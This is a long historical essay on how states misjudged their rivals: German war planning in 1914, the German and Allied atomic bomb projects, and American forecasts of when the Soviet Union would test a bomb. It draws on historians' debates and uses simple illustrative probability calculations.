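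More worryingly, the same evidence gave reason to doubt that Germany could win quickly. Japan fought only one enemy, at the far end of a single railway from European Russia, and still needed nineteen months to obtain peace. Schlieffen's plan required a decisive victory over a stronger army in six weeks.

The German staff had heard similar doubts from its most admired former chief. In 1890 the elder Moltke warned that the next war might last seven years, or even thirty, because modern states had too many resources to accept one defeat as final. His later plans had Germany stand on the defensive in the west and make only limited attacks in the east. Although nobody in 1914 could have known how to break a trench line, the staff could have known that a quick victory over France was unlikely, and it had Moltke's plans as an alternative.

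### The closing window

Moltke had doubts but pressed for war because he thought Germany's position would soon be much worse. Russia had begun a programme to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 per cent in four years, and was building railways that would bring its troops to the German border faster. The General Staff calculated that by 1917 at the latest Russia would be so strong that Germany could hardly hope to win. Moltke had called war unavoidable and said "the sooner the better" as early as December 1912.

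After the war, Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary in 1914, recalled a conversation with Moltke in May of that year. Moltke had told him that Germany could still match its enemies but would not be able to in two or three years, and had proposed that Jagow provoke a war soon. Jagow had a motive to blame the soldiers, but he reasoned the same way in a telegram of 18 July 1914. He wrote that Russia would crush Germany in a few years, and that although he did not want a preventive war, Germany should not avoid one if the occasion came.

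A decline in strength does not by itself make war attractive. Suppose, for illustration, that a German planner values victory at 1, defeat at 0 and continued peace at 0.8, and that any war reduces the value of the outcome by 0.1. He gives Germany a 50 per cent chance of winning now and 20 per cent in 1917, so war is worth 0.4 now and 0.1 later. If q is the chance that war will come later anyway, waiting is worth 0.1q + 0.8(1 − q). The planner should therefore prefer to wait unless he thinks q is above about 57 per cent.

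If the chance of winning now is really 30 per cent, war now is worth only 0.2, and q would have to exceed about 86 per cent. Optimism about the present and pessimism about the future thus both support going to war now. The belief that war was inevitable mattered most, and not every German leader held it. Van Evera quotes Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, a foreign secretary, who admitted in 1910 that neither France nor Britain wanted war and that only Germany was likely to start one.

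Historians dispute how far this reasoning caused the war, though their disagreement has narrowed. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that Germany bore the main responsibility and that trouble at home drove its leaders to expand. Marc Trachtenberg, whose essay H-Diplo/ISSF discusses, rejects much of Fischer's argument but agrees with the standard view that Germany fought a preventive war.

Russia's behaviour is harder to explain than Germany's. When only two sides are fighting, a year that improves one side's chance of winning must worsen the other's, so if 1914 was a good year for Germany because Russia was not ready, Russia should have wanted to delay the war. Snyder (2014), in *Better Now Than Later*, asked why all the continental great powers nevertheless regarded 1914 as a favourable moment, and concluded that theories of rational bargaining cannot fully explain it.

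Snyder's answer, summarised in Good Authority's *Five lessons for China about 'peaceful rise' from 1914* (2014), begins with alliances. France and Russia were firmly committed to each other in 1914, but each feared it might have to face Germany alone in a later crisis. If they backed down, Germany and Austria could also win allies in the Balkans and threaten Russian trade through the Turkish Straits. Russia's choice was between fighting in 1914 with France and fighting later, perhaps without it. Snyder adds that the widespread faith in offensive warfare made these fears worse, because even a small advantage seemed enough for an enemy to win outright.

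In *Everyone's Favorite Year for War* (Snyder and Levy, 2015), the political scientist Jack Levy questioned whether every power thought 1914 a good year for war. Russia is the most doubtful case. Its army programme still had about three years to run, and accepting war because retreat looks worse is different from thinking the year a good one. The evidence that leaders expected their position to weaken is much stronger for Germany and for Austria-Hungary, whose war minister said in July 1914 that the balance of power must shift against them.

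### Did German planners expect a short war?

For decades most historians held that Europe's leaders had shared a short-war illusion. Van Evera's "cult of the offensive" is a broader claim that both soldiers and civilians believed attackers had the advantage. He argues that this belief made expansion look easy, small delays look fatal and shifts in army size look decisive. Jack Snyder's 1984 book, published the same year as Van Evera's article, put more weight on the interests and habits of general staffs.

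Van Evera has plenty of quotations to support him. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg expected a "brief storm", and the Bavarian envoy in Berlin reported that the General Staff counted on defeating France within four weeks. Some of his evidence is weaker. The Kaiser told departing troops that they would be home before the leaves fell, but a ruler would say that to soldiers whether or not he believed it. Van Evera also took several statements about German expansion from *Conquest and Kultur*, a collection that the American government printed in 1917, when it was at war with Germany and had good reason to choose the most alarming passages.

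From the 1990s, historians used newly available German military records to question the short-war illusion. Herwig, in *Germany and the short-war illusion* (2002), was among those who argued that the leading planners had not shared it. Lieber went further in *The New History of World War I* (2007), arguing that German leaders went to war to dominate the continent and knew the war would almost certainly be long and bloody. In his account, they had no bold plan for a quick victory, did not misjudge modern war and did not attack for fear that their enemies would move first.

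Moltke's conduct supports much of this. He kept the Netherlands neutral so that Germany could survive a blockade, and he tried to build up long-term stocks, though the War Ministry stopped him. In a memorandum to the chancellor on 29 July 1914, he wrote that the coming war would destroy "for decades to come, almost all of European civilization" (Moltke 1914, in *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*). He also urged in it a quick decision, because the military situation was getting worse by the day.

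Snyder replied to Lieber in *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I* (Snyder and Lieber 2008), and in 2014 he still argued that all the continental powers had attacked in the mistaken belief that this was the best way to defend themselves. The two sides disagree less than they appear to about the fear of a first move. Van Evera claimed only that the war was "in some modest measure preemptive", and he thought this applied more to Russia and France than to Germany.

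Much of the disagreement disappears if one separates the length of the whole war from the length of the campaign against France. Moltke could expect years of fighting against Russia and Britain and still believe that he would defeat France in the first great battles, as he wrote in 1911. According to the encyclopedia, German officers disagreed about how long the war would last but agreed on the need for a strong offensive. Lieber is therefore right that "short-war illusion" is a poor description of Moltke. He is much less convincing when he denies that Germany had a plan for quick victory, because Moltke called for an early decision in the west in his memoranda of both 1911 and 1912.

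The German state did not act on Moltke's pessimism, and by the autumn of 1914 its army was running short of shells. If Moltke expected a long war while the War Ministry prepared for a short one, Germany as a whole made the optimistic error even though its most important planner partly avoided it.

### How the case scores

Germany and France both made optimistic errors about their own strength. Germany overestimated what exhausted infantry could do in forty days, and France expected too much from its soldiers' courage against machine guns. Their military staffs could have foreseen both errors, although the scale of the trench stalemate was harder to predict.

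Their judgements of their rivals are more mixed. France was too optimistic about the number of German troops it would meet. Germany was too optimistic about how long Russia would take to attack and how badly France's first defeats would weaken it. But Germany probably overestimated Russia's future strength. Its victory over the Russians at Tannenberg in 1914 suggests this, although nobody can say how the Russian army would have fought in 1917 if the war had not already begun.

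Moltke and Germany's civilian leaders were optimistic about containing a war, though Moltke was not optimistic about its consequences. He hoped that Belgium would give way under pressure, and Jagow had predicted that Britain would stay neutral. Germany had also lost control over where it would fight. When the Kaiser asked on 1 August to send the army east instead of west, Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of millions.

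| Condition | How far it was present in 1914 | Error it encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| **Hidden evidence** | Weakly. Germany knew that Russia was speeding up, and confirmed the Russian general mobilisation in under a day | Alarmist: Russia and France feared secret German preparations |
| **Interested assessor** | Clearly. From late 1912 the General Staff was campaigning for a much larger army | Alarmist about Russia |
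| **No outside check** | Strongly in Germany. The chancellor accepted the war plan, and only the Kaiser could coordinate army, navy and government | Optimistic about the plan |
| **Proxy measure** | Clearly. Staffs counted days to mobilise, battalions and rates of fire | Optimistic about attack, alarmist about delay |
| **Mirror-imaging** | Clearly in France, which expected Germany to distrust reservists as it did | Optimistic |
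| **Closing window** | Very strongly in Germany and Austria-Hungary | Alarmist about the future, optimistic about the present |
| **No trial in advance** | Partly. Manchuria was a trial of the weapons, but nothing could test the whole plan | Optimistic |

A trial helps only if somebody acts on the result. German naval plans relied on a close British blockade, which Britain had given up, so in 1913 the German naval staff held a war game of an attack on the Royal Navy in British waters. The German fleet was destroyed in the game. The navy never produced another plan, and it went to war the next year without a strategy for its battleships.

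## The German and Allied atomic projects, 1939 to 1945

The scientists who began work on atomic weapons in 1939 could see very little of what the other side was doing, whereas the general staffs of 1914 could count one another's divisions and trains. The two sides guessed wrong in opposite directions. British and American physicists feared for years that Germany was ahead, although it never started a full bomb programme. German physicists believed they were ahead until they heard about Hiroshima, by which time they were years behind.

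### The Allied fear

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons and found what looked like barium, an element little more than half as heavy. Lise Meitner, a former colleague who had fled to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. Each split, or fission, releases energy and about two neutrons, which can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. Physicists everywhere could read about this in journals and see that uranium might make an explosive.

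On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that another refugee physicist, Leo Szilard, had largely written. It warned that a single bomb, carried by boat into a port, might destroy the whole port (reprinted in Carnegie Endowment, 2005). The evidence about Germany was thin. Einstein (1939) reported that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines, and that Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the son of a senior German official, was attached to a Berlin institute that was repeating American uranium experiments. Both facts were consistent with ordinary research as well as a bomb project.

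The refugees had other, stronger reasons for alarm. They knew German physics firsthand, and they knew that fission had been discovered in Germany. Many believed that Germany might be as much as two years ahead, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. The Allies later learned that Germany was collecting heavy water, which slows neutrons and had no obvious use except in a uranium chain reaction. After the Allies damaged the Norwegian plant that made the heavy water, the Germans quickly rebuilt the plant, according to HistoryNet.

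An error in physics made the danger look even closer. A uranium bomb needs the lighter form of uranium, uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees in Birmingham, estimated that the critical mass of uranium-235, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction, was 600 grams. The true figure is between 50 and 60 kilograms. The estimate made a bomb seem easier to build than it was, and if 600 grams had been enough, Germany could have hoped to build one too. Their reasoning was otherwise sound, and it persuaded first the British and then the Americans to try. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme on 9 October 1941.

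### Germany decides against a bomb

The German army took over uranium research in September 1939 and brought in about a hundred scientists, among them Hahn and Werner Heisenberg, the country's most eminent physicist. By 1941 Heisenberg had concluded that a bomb was possible in principle but would take many years. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (Gottstein 2016), a sympathetic account by a physicist who later worked under him, adds that he thought a bomb was beyond Germany's means in wartime, and probably beyond its enemies' too.

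In December 1941, with the Russian campaign going badly, Germany ordered an end to research that would not produce results in time for the war. Reviewers then found that atomic bombs could not be ready in time, according to the historian Mark Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024). The army handed the project to the civilian Reich Research Council. In June 1942 the physicists told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb would take at least three to five years, and he agreed to support a small reactor. The whole wartime project cost about 10 million marks, while the V-2 rocket, which Speer backed instead, cost 2 billion.

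Heisenberg later explained how he reached a similar figure, in an account published by Stadt Haigerloch, the town where his last reactor stood. He estimated that making enough heavy water would take one to three years, and that making enough plutonium, an artificial element that can replace uranium-235 in a bomb, would take another three. This forecast was quite good. The Americans took three years to build their first bombs after formally starting their project in August 1942. A German project that began in June 1942 and went equally well would have finished just after Germany surrendered.

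In *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) use the costs and timings of the American project to estimate what Germany could have done. They judge that a uranium bomb was out of reach. The American plants that separated uranium-235 cost about $1.2 billion and by the end of the war used almost 1 per cent of the country's electricity, and German plants of that size would have been easy to bomb. A few plutonium bombs might just have been possible by 1944 if Germany had started an all-out effort by about mid-1940, but it had just beaten France then and seemed not to need them.

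The physicists also had personal reasons for caution. One of them, Erich Bagge, said in 1945 that if Germany had spent 10 billion marks and failed, "all physicists would have had their heads cut off." This fear gave them a reason to overstate the project's difficulty, but their estimate was sound regardless. Their serious mistake was to assume that no other country could manage a project that was too large for Germany.

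### What the Allies could find out

German secrecy was far from complete. Popp and his co-authors note that some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays appeared in German journals during the war, many by the people a bomb project would have needed most. Peierls read the German journals in the first years of the war and concluded that Germany had no crash programme. In August 1942 he and Klaus Fuchs surveyed the latest papers and again found little to worry about. The Americans probably never made such a study.

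Published papers could also be a deception. Fuchs had allowed for this in an earlier report, probably from late 1941, on a German paper about separating isotopes. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, raised the same possibility in March 1944 about a German article on uranium that, taken at face value, suggested the Germans were very far behind. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who escaped to Britain in the autumn of 1943, recalled that intelligence reports had by then ruled out a German bomb before the end of the war. But Bohr wrote this more than a decade later, in a draft letter to Heisenberg that he never sent, and he may have remembered the evidence as clearer than it was.

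In the autumn of 1943 General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, created the Alsos mission to find direct evidence about the German project. The mission was a small team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies through Europe. Its chief scientist was Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist who knew many of the German scientists. In November 1944 the team reached Strasbourg, where Germany had installed several leading physicists at the university, and found papers showing that Germany had no large-scale bomb project.

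After others in Alsos had stopped worrying, Gerard Kuiper, an astronomer with the mission, wrote in a letter of 13 March 1945 that he still feared Germany might win if it developed "certain high explosives" in time. The Rider Institute (2025) prints the letter in a compilation that disputes the standard history. Six weeks later American troops reached Heisenberg's laboratory at Haigerloch and found a small test reactor that had never sustained a chain reaction, which the Americans had achieved in December 1942.

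### Farm Hall, 6 August 1945

From July 1945 the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recorded them. On the evening of 6 August an officer told Hahn that an atomic bomb had fallen on Japan, and Hahn told the others at dinner. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, Heisenberg replied, "I don’t believe a word of the whole thing," and suggested that some American amateur had bluffed his own government. The scientists accepted the news only after the official BBC announcement at nine o'clock.

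Even then they kept believing they were ahead in something. The next morning Weizsäcker inferred from a newspaper that the Allies had no working reactor, and that German research would therefore still be valuable. Heisenberg saw "a possibility of making money". Goudsmit had encouraged this belief in May, when he told Heisenberg that American physicists had been too busy with other war work to do much about uranium.

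Later that evening Heisenberg tried to explain the bomb to Hahn. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein examines his reasoning in a commentary for The New York Review of Books (1992). A large explosion needs about 10²⁴ fissions. If each fission causes two more, reaching that number takes about 80 generations, because 2⁸⁰ is about 10²⁴. Neutrons move in random directions, so after 80 steps the chain typically ends about √80, or nine, steps from where it began. Heisenberg estimated that a sphere big enough to contain the whole path would weigh about a ton.

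But if each fission frees two neutrons, nearly half can escape through the surface of the uranium and the reaction will still grow. The critical mass is the mass at which neutron losses and gains balance, and it is much smaller than Heisenberg's sphere. Because weight grows with the cube of the radius, a sphere 2.6 times too wide is about 18 times too heavy. Heisenberg told Hahn that "quite honestly" he had never worked it out, because he had not believed that anyone could obtain pure uranium-235. On 14 August he gave his colleagues a lecture that used the right theory and put the critical mass at 16 kilograms.

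### The dispute over the transcripts

On the first evening, Weizsäcker said the physicists had not built a bomb because they "didn't want to do it, on principle". Hahn did not believe him, and Bagge called the claim absurd. Bagge remembered a meeting in September 1939 at which senior physicists had insisted that the work must be done. *Bomb Apologetics*, published in Physics Today in 1995, describes Weizsäcker's explanation as self-serving. The journalist Robert Jungk popularised a stronger version in 1956, in which Heisenberg had secretly kept the bomb from Hitler. Heisenberg wrote to Jungk that he did not want readers to think he had resisted Hitler.

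Later writers disagree about what the error about critical mass shows. Peierls, quoted in *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020), thought the Germans overrated the difficulty of a bomb because they never calculated its size carefully. Hans Bethe, who worked at Los Alamos, took Heisenberg's mistake and quick correction as proof that he had never worked on a bomb, since he could have found the answer if he had tried. Walker calls the mistake a temporary confusion and argues that the German scientists worked as hard as they could with the means they had. Popp and his co-authors reply that nobody in Germany ever produced an equivalent of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, and that Germany never started a bomb programme that could have failed.

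The error probably did not determine Germany's decisions in 1942. An army report that spring put the critical mass at between 10 and 100 kilograms, and Hahn remembered Heisenberg citing 50. That range contains the true value, so the German army had a better estimate than the one that had convinced the British. Even if a bomb needed only 50 kilograms, Germany had no way to separate enough uranium in time. Peierls's explanation therefore fits Heisenberg in 1945 better than it fits the officials who made the decision in 1942. Bethe and Popp's group are right that nobody did the serious theoretical work, but this doesn't explain why. The physicists may have been reluctant, or they may have seen no point in designing a weapon whose material they could not make.

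The transcripts are better evidence of surprise than of motives. Only the English translation survives, and the speakers had good reason to prepare a story for the public. Heisenberg gave the others conflicting accounts of what he told a German official who asked him in 1944 whether America could build an atomic bomb. In one he answered no "with complete conviction", and in another he said it was absolutely possible. The group's shock is harder to dismiss. Walther Gerlach, who had run the project in its last phase, went to his room and wept, and the group quarrelled for hours about who was to blame.

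Carl Meyer and Günter Schwarz suggest that Heisenberg's disbelief was partly an act. In their view, he mentioned tons of uranium at dinner to avoid revealing what he knew, because he hoped to bargain with it. Gottstein thinks it more likely that he had forgotten his old estimate. Under either explanation, Heisenberg thought he knew something that the Americans did not.

### Why secrecy alarmed one side and reassured the other

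Both sides hid their work, so secrecy alone cannot explain why the Allies became frightened and the Germans complacent. Preston (2017) gives the usual explanation for the Allies' fear, that they had fragments of intelligence and feared the worst. But the Germans had just as much reason to fear the worst, because an American bomb would have fallen on them. Heisenberg's wife wrote that this possibility tormented him.

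Each side assumed that the other had reached the same conclusion about the bomb as it had. The Allies had decided that a bomb was feasible, so they assumed that able German physicists had decided the same and were hiding it. The Germans had decided that nobody could build one during the war, so American silence did not trouble them. This mirror-imaging produced an alarmist error among the Allies and an optimistic one among the Germans.

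American and British physicists stopped publishing on fission in 1940, and in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov inferred from this that the United States must be working on a bomb. Hahn remarked on the same gap in publications at Farm Hall, after Hiroshima. When Heisenberg published a book on cosmic rays, Soviet scientists correctly inferred that Germany was not working on a bomb. Both Germany and the United States could therefore have found useful evidence in a library, but the Germans did not look for it and the Americans did not look systematically.

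Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, describes how Germany radioed questions about heavy water and uranium rods to an agent in the United States in early 1945, without knowing that the FBI controlled him. The Germans did not ask about separating uranium-235, and they do not seem to have suspected that the Americans were already running huge reactors that used graphite instead of heavy water. They were looking for a project like their own, and the Allies had made a similar mistake when they treated German heavy water as a proxy for a bomb.

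The Americans also deliberately encouraged complacency. According to the historian Stan Norris, Groves learned in June 1944 that the United States had caught some German agents, and his security staff proposed radioing Berlin that no atomic work was going on. Groves preferred to report a little work by unimportant people at a few universities, because a small effort was easier to believe than none. Anyone in Berlin who wondered why the message left out Enrico Fermi, who had built the first reactor, might have realized it was false.

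### Was the Allied race a mistake?

In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), Haydn Belfield, a researcher on global risks, argues that the Allied programme rested on its scientists' false belief that they were racing Hitler to a bomb. Germany decided in 1942 not to try to build one. Belfield thinks that the United States would not have made such an effort without the scientists' advocacy, and that they may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. Without the race, the bomb might have arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, when international control would have had a better chance. Belfield concludes from this case and the missile gap that anyone considering a race should first find out whether the rival is racing, and be suspicious when secrecy makes this hard to check.

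The claim about timing is plausible, since it is hard to imagine a peacetime Congress paying for Oak Ridge and Hanford, the two large plants that made bomb material. The hope about Stalin is a guess, as Belfield admits. He also concedes that the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante" to press for a bomb. Readers of his essay objected that he was judging in hindsight and had given little weight to cases in which states underrated a rival, such as the American forecast that a Soviet bomb would take a decade.

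The dates support the argument that the Allied bomb programme was reasonable insurance against a German bomb. Roosevelt approved the programme in October 1941, two months before the German order that led the army to withdraw. When he approved it, Germany still had an active military project with an undecided future, so even perfect intelligence could not have shown that Germany was out of the race.

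A check in late 1942 would have been much more useful. The Americans began work on the sites for their largest plants only in February 1943, so most of the money was still unspent. But a spy's findings would have been confusing. In the middle of 1942 Heisenberg's group in Leipzig and Fermi's in Chicago had reached about the same point in reactor physics, since both had built experimental piles that multiplied neutrons. Fermi had far more material, however, with more than 40 tonnes of uranium metal and oxide by December, compared with the 570 kilograms of uranium used in Leipzig. An analyst who compared only the laboratories would have concluded that the race was close, although Germany was barely a rival in industrial production.

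Suppose, for illustration, that an Allied official in 1941 saw a 30 per cent chance that Germany had a crash programme, and that leading German physicists would have kept publishing normally 20 per cent of the time if it existed, perhaps to deceive, and 90 per cent of the time if it did not. Seeing them publish normally should lower the official's estimate to (0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9), or about 9 per cent, which is still enough to justify heavy spending to guard against a Nazi monopoly. If a real programme had only a 5 per cent chance of leaving no trace in the Strasbourg papers, finding no trace there would reduce the estimate from 9 per cent to about half of one per cent.

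On these numbers, the Allies were right to begin and to continue through 1943, even though they overestimated Germany. Belfield's advice to keep checking still holds. The German case, which he does not use, strengthens it, because checking on a rival can reveal a danger as easily as it can rule one out. If Heisenberg and his colleagues had asked whether they were in a race, they might have discovered that they were losing it.

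### After Strasbourg

The weakest part of the Allied record is the response to the news that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, recalled that he had kept working because he could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut (quoted in Underwood, 2009, *Joseph Rotblat*). He resigned when he learned, towards the end of 1944, that Germany had long since given up. No other scientist left for that reason. Belfield quotes Daniel Ellsberg as saying that officials threatened to deport Rotblat if he told his colleagues why he was leaving.

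Popp and his co-authors think that by 1944 the Manhattan Project had become too large and expensive for anyone to consider stopping it. The workforce peaked at about 125,000 in the middle of that year, and the first plutonium reactor at Hanford started up in September. Stopping would have recovered little of the money already spent, and the war against Japan continued. But Japan, like Germany, could not build a bomb, and according to the CERN Courier this was common knowledge at Los Alamos. From the end of 1944, the Allies no longer needed the bomb as protection against another country's.

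There were other reasons to finish the bomb, such as ending the war with Japan or gaining an advantage over the Soviet Union. Rotblat told The New York Review of Books that he had heard Groves give the second reason at a dinner in early 1944. Either reason might have been enough, but most of the scientists had joined for a different one. Both also raised questions that everyone had postponed because of the race with Germany, such as whether to use the bomb on a city and what to tell the Soviet Union. The government should have reviewed the project that winter, even if it would probably have decided to continue. In July 1945 Szilard and some seventy other scientists tried to reopen the matter with a petition reminding the president that they had meant the bomb as a defence against Germany. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, kept it from reaching him.

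## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States tested an atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and was the only country with one until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. American officials and scientists, who had overestimated the German project, mostly expected this monopoly to last much longer than it did.

### Forecasts of a Soviet bomb

In September 1944 Vannevar Bush, who ran the American government's wartime research, and his deputy James Conant warned the secretary of war that a country with good scientists and industry could catch up in three or four years. In June 1945 a committee of Manhattan Project scientists led by the physicist James Franck estimated that the Soviet Union would need about as long. According to Houghton's *The Principal Uncertainty* (2013), the committee reasoned that Soviet physicists had known the basic facts since 1940 and could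 retrace the American steps.

General Groves gave three different estimates in three months of how long another country would need to build an atomic bomb. Gordin reports in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that Groves told the War Department in September 1945 that the Soviet Union would need 7 to 10 years at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives 5 to 20 years. At the November hearings of the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945), he said that a country working in complete secrecy would need 15 to 20 years, "more likely the latter", but that with American, British and Swiss help it might need only 5 to 7. When the chairman asked whether this was a guess, Groves said it was. He had based it on "what it took us", he said, and the true figure might be 40 or 50 years.

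The CIA and its short-lived predecessor produced the official estimates, which Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces from 1946 onwards.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | When a Soviet bomb was expected | Main reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franck committee | June 1945 | 1948 or 1949 | Soviet physicists were able and knew the basic science |
| Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, if the work was secret | The American effort, and the weakness of Soviet industry |
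| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 | Motive, talent, technology and access to uranium |
| CIA's predecessor | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 | Soviet science and industry, and American experience |
| CIA | December 1947 | Probably not before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 | Shortage of ore and equipment |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | By January 1951 | Shortage of ore |
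| CIA | July 1948 to September 1949 | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest | Shortage of ore |

Steury observes that the CIA's estimates became more precise and less accurate as the analysts worked on them. Bush's opinion also became less accurate. In *Modern Arms and Free Men* (1949), he wrote that informed opinion now expected a longer wait for a Soviet bomb than it had just after the war.

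Guesses about when the Soviet Union would get the bomb ranged from two years to never, so some were bound to be close, and an accurate guess does not prove the reasoning behind it was good. Gordin argues that the physicists were right partly by luck. They thought the physics was the hard part, but the Soviet Union's main difficulties were the ones Groves named, such as scarce uranium and ruined factories. Gordin also notes that forecasters seldom said whether they meant a first test, a stockpile or a bomb that could reach America, which let people keep saying "five years" in 1945, 1947 and 1949.

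Many forecasters also had a stake in how long the monopoly was expected to last. Most of the scientists who predicted a short monopoly wanted international control of atomic energy, which a short monopoly would have made urgent. Groves opposed international control and expected a long monopoly. Gordin adds that the Air Force, which would deliver American bombs, preferred short forecasts, while the Navy preferred long ones. With interests on both sides, an official would have had to judge the forecasts by the reasons given for them. Houghton says that people in power instead discounted the scientists' warnings because the scientists were campaigning for international control.

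### How the Americans detected the test

In September 1947 Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, made the air force responsible for detecting foreign nuclear tests. By the spring of 1949 its weather planes were routinely carrying filters to catch radioactive dust. According to an official account released by the National Security Archive, this was two years before the earliest date analysts expected a foreign test.

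According to Burr (2009), a plane flew from Misawa in Japan to Alaska on 3 September 1949, and technicians using a Geiger counter found traces of radioactivity on its filters. This was the system's 112th alert, and the previous 111 had natural causes such as earthquakes. More American planes collected samples, British planes intercepted the same air mass north of Scotland, and the Navy found debris in rainwater in Alaska and Washington.

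Chemists could date the debris because the products of fission decay at different known rates. Suppose one product loses half its atoms every 12 days and another every 48 days. After 24 days, a quarter of the first and about 70 per cent of the second remain, so the ratio shows how much time has passed. The analysts concluded that a plutonium bomb had exploded between 27 and 30 August, and meteorologists traced the air back to the Soviet Union.

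On 9 September the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told President Truman about abnormal radioactivity over the North Pacific, as Foreign Policy recounts. Louis Johnson, the defense secretary, thought a Soviet reactor might have blown up. A panel of scientists under Bush reported on 20 September that the radioactivity came from a bomb. On the same day the CIA issued a memorandum that again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date of the first Soviet bomb.

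Truman (1949) announced the Soviet test on 23 September in *Atomic Explosion Occurs in the U.S.S.R*. According to History News Network, the White House wanted to speak before the Kremlin could boast about it. But Soviet leaders had meant to keep the test secret and did not know the Americans could detect it. Without the detection flights, American analysts might have kept predicting a first Soviet bomb in 1953 even after the Soviet Union had built several.

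### Ore that the Americans did not control

The estimates were based mainly on the supply of uranium ore. In June 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill set up the Combined Development Trust to gain control of the world's supply. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Manhattan Project paid tens of millions of dollars for this work into Groves's personal bank account to avoid questions from Congress. In December 1945 Groves reported that the Trust's countries controlled 97 per cent of the output of the countries then producing uranium (*The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, 1945).

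That figure covered only existing mines. In the same letter, Groves also considered large low-grade deposits that a state might develop regardless of cost. The Trust's countries held only 35 per cent of these, and Russia and Argentina held the rest. Groves thought Russia probably could not use its ore unless it completely disregarded cost, as Stalin then did.

The best ore outside Soviet reach was at least 50 per cent uranium, whereas Soviet ore was often only 1 or 2 per cent. Producing a ton of uranium from such poor ore meant mining and milling at least 50 tons instead of two, but it required no new science. The Soviet Union was digging usable ore in the Urals by 1946, without the CIA's knowledge. It also controlled mines in Czechoslovakia and opened others in occupied Saxony that grew well beyond their pre-war size. The CIA relied on pre-war geological surveys, but few people had looked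 for uranium before the war, when industry used it mainly as a yellow pigment.

Evidence that the surveys were wrong came from Bitterfeld, a chemical centre in the Soviet zone of Germany. Late in 1946 an engineer there reported that his plant was making very pure calcium for the Soviet Union. By January 1947 the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for calcium of this purity on such a scale was turning uranium compounds into metal. Shipping papers later showed three railway wagons of the calcium leaving for a Soviet uranium plant, and wartime aerial photographs supported the engineer's production figures.

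Each atom of uranium requires two atoms of calcium, which together weigh about a third as much, so 30 tons of calcium could yield at most about 90 tons of uranium metal. The CIA's calculation allowed for up to 60 tons a month, enough to supply two large plutonium reactors. But the analysts trusted the old surveys over the new shipments. They estimated that the Soviet Union had only 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in the ground, and concluded that it could not support such a project.

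Even the 514 tons should have worried the Americans, because Groves had called 100 tons of uranium and thorium a practicable minimum working stock for an atomic project. By their own figures, a shortage of ore could limit the size of a Soviet arsenal, but it was a poor reason to expect the first Soviet bomb to come late.

Gordin believes that the Trust's purchases significantly slowed the Soviet project. The policy, a forerunner of later American controls on AI chip exports, was therefore not a failure. The mistake was to assume that the purchases would block the Soviet project rather than slow it, and then to use that assumption to estimate when the Soviets would have a bomb.

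### What spies were worth

The Soviet Union also had help from inside the Manhattan Project. Klaus Fuchs went to Los Alamos with the British team and passed on details of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb copied the design of the one the Americans had dropped on Nagasaki. Burr estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

If so, without spies the Soviet test would have come between August 1950 and August 1951, which is after mid-1950, the earliest date the CIA had called possible, and close to the forecast by Bethe and Seitz. Espionage can thus explain why the test came before the CIA's earliest date. But it explains at most about half of the nearly four years between the test and mid-1953, and very little of Groves's error.

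Stolen plans let Soviet engineers skip failed designs and decide sooner what to build, but the country still needed mines, reactors and chemical plants to produce plutonium. Some of the most useful information was already public. Hiroshima had shown that a bomb would work, and Groves told the Senate that choosing the right route mattered less now that others knew the Americans had succeeded.

Groves allowed the Soviet Union 15 to 20 years to do what had taken the United States about three. Gordin says that Groves knew more than anyone about Soviet spying but seems not to have accounted for it in his forecast. In July 1950, five months after Fuchs's confession became public, the CIA was still denying that the Soviet Union had benefited from spying on the Manhattan Project.

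### American industry as the yardstick

Groves had at least asked people who knew Soviet factories. In May 1945 he telephoned G. W. Read of DuPont, which had built the plutonium works at Hanford and an ammonia plant in Moscow (Houghton 2014, *(W)Archives*). Read said that Soviet mechanics at the Moscow plant let the machinery "pound itself to death", and he thought the Soviets would not live long enough to build a plant like Hanford.

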